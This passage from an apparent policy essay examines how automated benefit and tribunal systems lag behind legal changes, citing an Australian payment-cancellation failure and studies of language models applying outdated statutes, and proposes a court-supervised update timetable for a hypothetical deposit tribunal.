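The second Australian failure followed a change in the law by Parliament and involved no court. Job seekers there must do things such as attend appointments, and those who repeatedly fail to do so without a reasonable excuse can lose their benefit. Until April 2022, the law required officials to cut or cancel the payment at that point. Parliament then gave officials a choice, so they had to consider the person's circumstances first, but the computer system kept cancelling payments automatically.

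The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people lost their payments this way before the department responsible paused the cancellations in July 2024, 27 months after the law changed. Another 45 lost theirs after the pause, under a related provision that the department did not suspend until September.

The employment department missed a change that it had developed itself. But it only wrote the policy, while Services Australia made the payments, and the Ombudsman found that the two agencies had not consulted each other enough while drafting the law. Quality checks at both agencies missed the error. The written policies had not changed either, so a checker who compared the decisions with the policy manual would probably have judged the decisions correct.

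Someone whose payment stops cannot tell whether the agency is refusing to apply the new law or is slow to update its system, and the two delays lasted about equally long. The difference is that an agency that is merely behind should stop the automated decisions once a responsible official knows about the problem. The Ombudsman criticised a "significant delay" between discovery and the pause, which suggests how easily lag can turn into something closer to refusal.

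### Can language models drop the old rule?

The cancellations came from a conventional system, which follows its written rules until somebody rewrites them. A language model has also learned the old law from its training, so it may keep applying that law after somebody gives it the new one.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests whether AI models apply changes in the law, using 312 questions about German statutes. In one, a tenant emails her landlord in February 2025 to object to the end of her tenancy. The email is valid because the law changed on 1 January 2025. Before then, she needed a signed letter. When the models had to rely on memory for amendments made after their training, they reached the right result on about 40 percent of the questions, but never by the right reasoning. A tribunal that checked only the outcomes would have thought the models knew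 some of the new law.

Results improved substantially when the researchers' software worked out the date of the events and gave the model only the version of the statute in force on that date. Letting the models search the web was less reliable, because they often picked the newest law even when the events came before it. This happened, for example, in a case where police had ordered a blood test five months before an amendment let them do so without a judge. The deposit tribunal would face this problem constantly, because tenancies that began under one rule would end under another.

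The test has limits. A language model wrote the questions, though experts checked them, and another model graded the answers. The newest systems tested, such as ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, are now several releases old. The test also included only changes to statutes, which have a fixed text. A court ruling on chargers would be harder to apply because the software would have to work out which cases the ruling covered.

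Training a model on newer material may not be enough either. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI tools on 60 problems in Indian contract law. On settled topics such as offer and acceptance, the tools scored between 80 and 100 percent. On ten problems about a 2018 amendment and related developments, GPT-5.2 got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. Ten problems is a very small sample. The amendment was eight years old, so it was probably in the models' training data. The researchers suspect that the much larger body of older law outweighed it, though they could not inspect the models to check. LawShift, a 2025 study cited in *CALRK-Bench*, also found that models often fail to adjust their judgments after a statute changes.

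So the tribunal would do better to give the model the ruling for tenants, along with the dates it covers, in every charger claim, and to remove the old charger decisions from anything the model can look up. It should not expect that single ruling to outweigh hundreds of old decisions for landlords in the model's training data.

### An update procedure for the charger ruling

Suppose the court rules that landlords cannot deduct for a charger they agreed to in writing. The tribunal could follow the timetable below. The 120-day period comes from the Social Security rule, and the other dates are invented.

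| Day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The court | Gives its ruling, and the software stops deciding charger claims |
| 14 | A named official | Announces whether the ministry will appeal |
| 60 | A lawyer and an engineer | Finish turning the ruling into rules, instructions and test claims |
| 90 | A judge | Reviews the test results |
| 120 | The named official | Releases the new version and the claims on hold |
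| 365 | The tribunal | Finishes reopening old charger decisions |

One official needs to be responsible for the whole process, because in both Australian cases the people who knew the law and the people who ran the system worked in different places. She should keep a public list of every ruling that affects the tribunal, showing whether the software already follows it. Tenants' advisers could then see which rulings the software is late in applying, without inferring this from individual refunds.

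Holding claims about chargers is easy, since only about 13 would arrive in 120 days. If the ruling were about cleaning, the most common kind of dispute, more than 21,000 claims would build up in that time. In that case, the tribunal could release the undisputed part of each deposit and give the most urgent claims to human judges.

Turning the ruling into software involves choices that can change its meaning, as they did in the speed-limit experiment that Crootof describes. For example, someone has to decide whether a text message counts as agreement in writing. A lawyer should record each choice and send the real doubts back to the court.

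The tribunal needs more test claims, and more varied ones, than the dozen examples the judges might attach to their answer. A program that is right 90 percent of the time would get all twelve right more than a quarter of the time. A program would have to get 59 in a row right before the tribunal could be 95 percent confident that it was right at least 95 percent of the time. A person could check the results and reasoning of 59 claims in about 20 hours. Some should concern tenancies that ended before the ruling took effect, and others television brackets, where nothing ought to change. The tribunal could also rerun last year's claims, as it might when it changes programs, to see whether the update had accidentally altered any other decisions.

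Test claims also go out of date when the law changes. *PoliLegalLM* (2026), a paper on a Chinese legal model, reports that some answers in a standard benchmark had become wrong because the law had changed. The developers added "as of September 2023" to the questions so that a model would not lose marks for knowing the current law. If the deposit tribunal kept its old charger tests, an engineer might see the corrected software fail them and put the mistake back.

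Reopening past decisions is the most contentious step. Courts normally leave finished cases alone when the law changes, because people need to rely on a result, and a landlord may have spent the £300 years ago. But the tribunal would have made the same mistake in everyone's case, and it would have a record of each decision. The ministry could refund five years of charger deductions itself, about £60,000, without seeking the money from the landlords. It should write to the tenants directly. Under the Social Security rule, people have to ask for a new decision, and a tenant who has moved twice since losing her deposit is unlikely to hear about a ruling on chargers.

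### Who holds the switch

This timetable would fix lag, because it mostly requires testing, consultation and setting a date. But a ministry that disliked the ruling could still follow every step slowly, interpret "agreed in writing" so narrowly that hardly any tenant qualified, or pay off anyone who complained.

The first protection against refusal is to let the court control whether the software may decide cases. If the judge has not approved the new version by day 120, charger claims should go to human judges until she does. This would protect tenants whether officials were stubborn or disorganised, but with only 40 charger claims a year it would put almost no pressure on the ministry. After a ruling on cleaning, the same rule would put a great deal of pressure on the ministry, because each month of delay would send more than 5,000 claims to human judges.

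Lower-level rulings need a different rule, since one tribunal member should not be able to stop a national system when other members disagree. The clause that Congress dropped in 1984 would suit these rulings better. Within, say, 60 days of a ruling that its method is unlawful, the agency would have to stop using it or appeal in public, and it could not end the appeal by paying the claimant. Under that rule, the Australian department would have had to stop averaging or defend it publicly by May 2017.

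The court could catch a narrow reading that looks like compliance by having someone submit a few invented charger claims every month, worded the way real tenants and letting agents word them. The operator would not know which claims were tests, so it could not treat them better than the rest. The software would have to handle the invented claims without paying anyone, which is a small engineering problem. If a judge fixed the right answer to each one beforehand, thirty a year would probably reveal within months that tenants with written consent were still losing.
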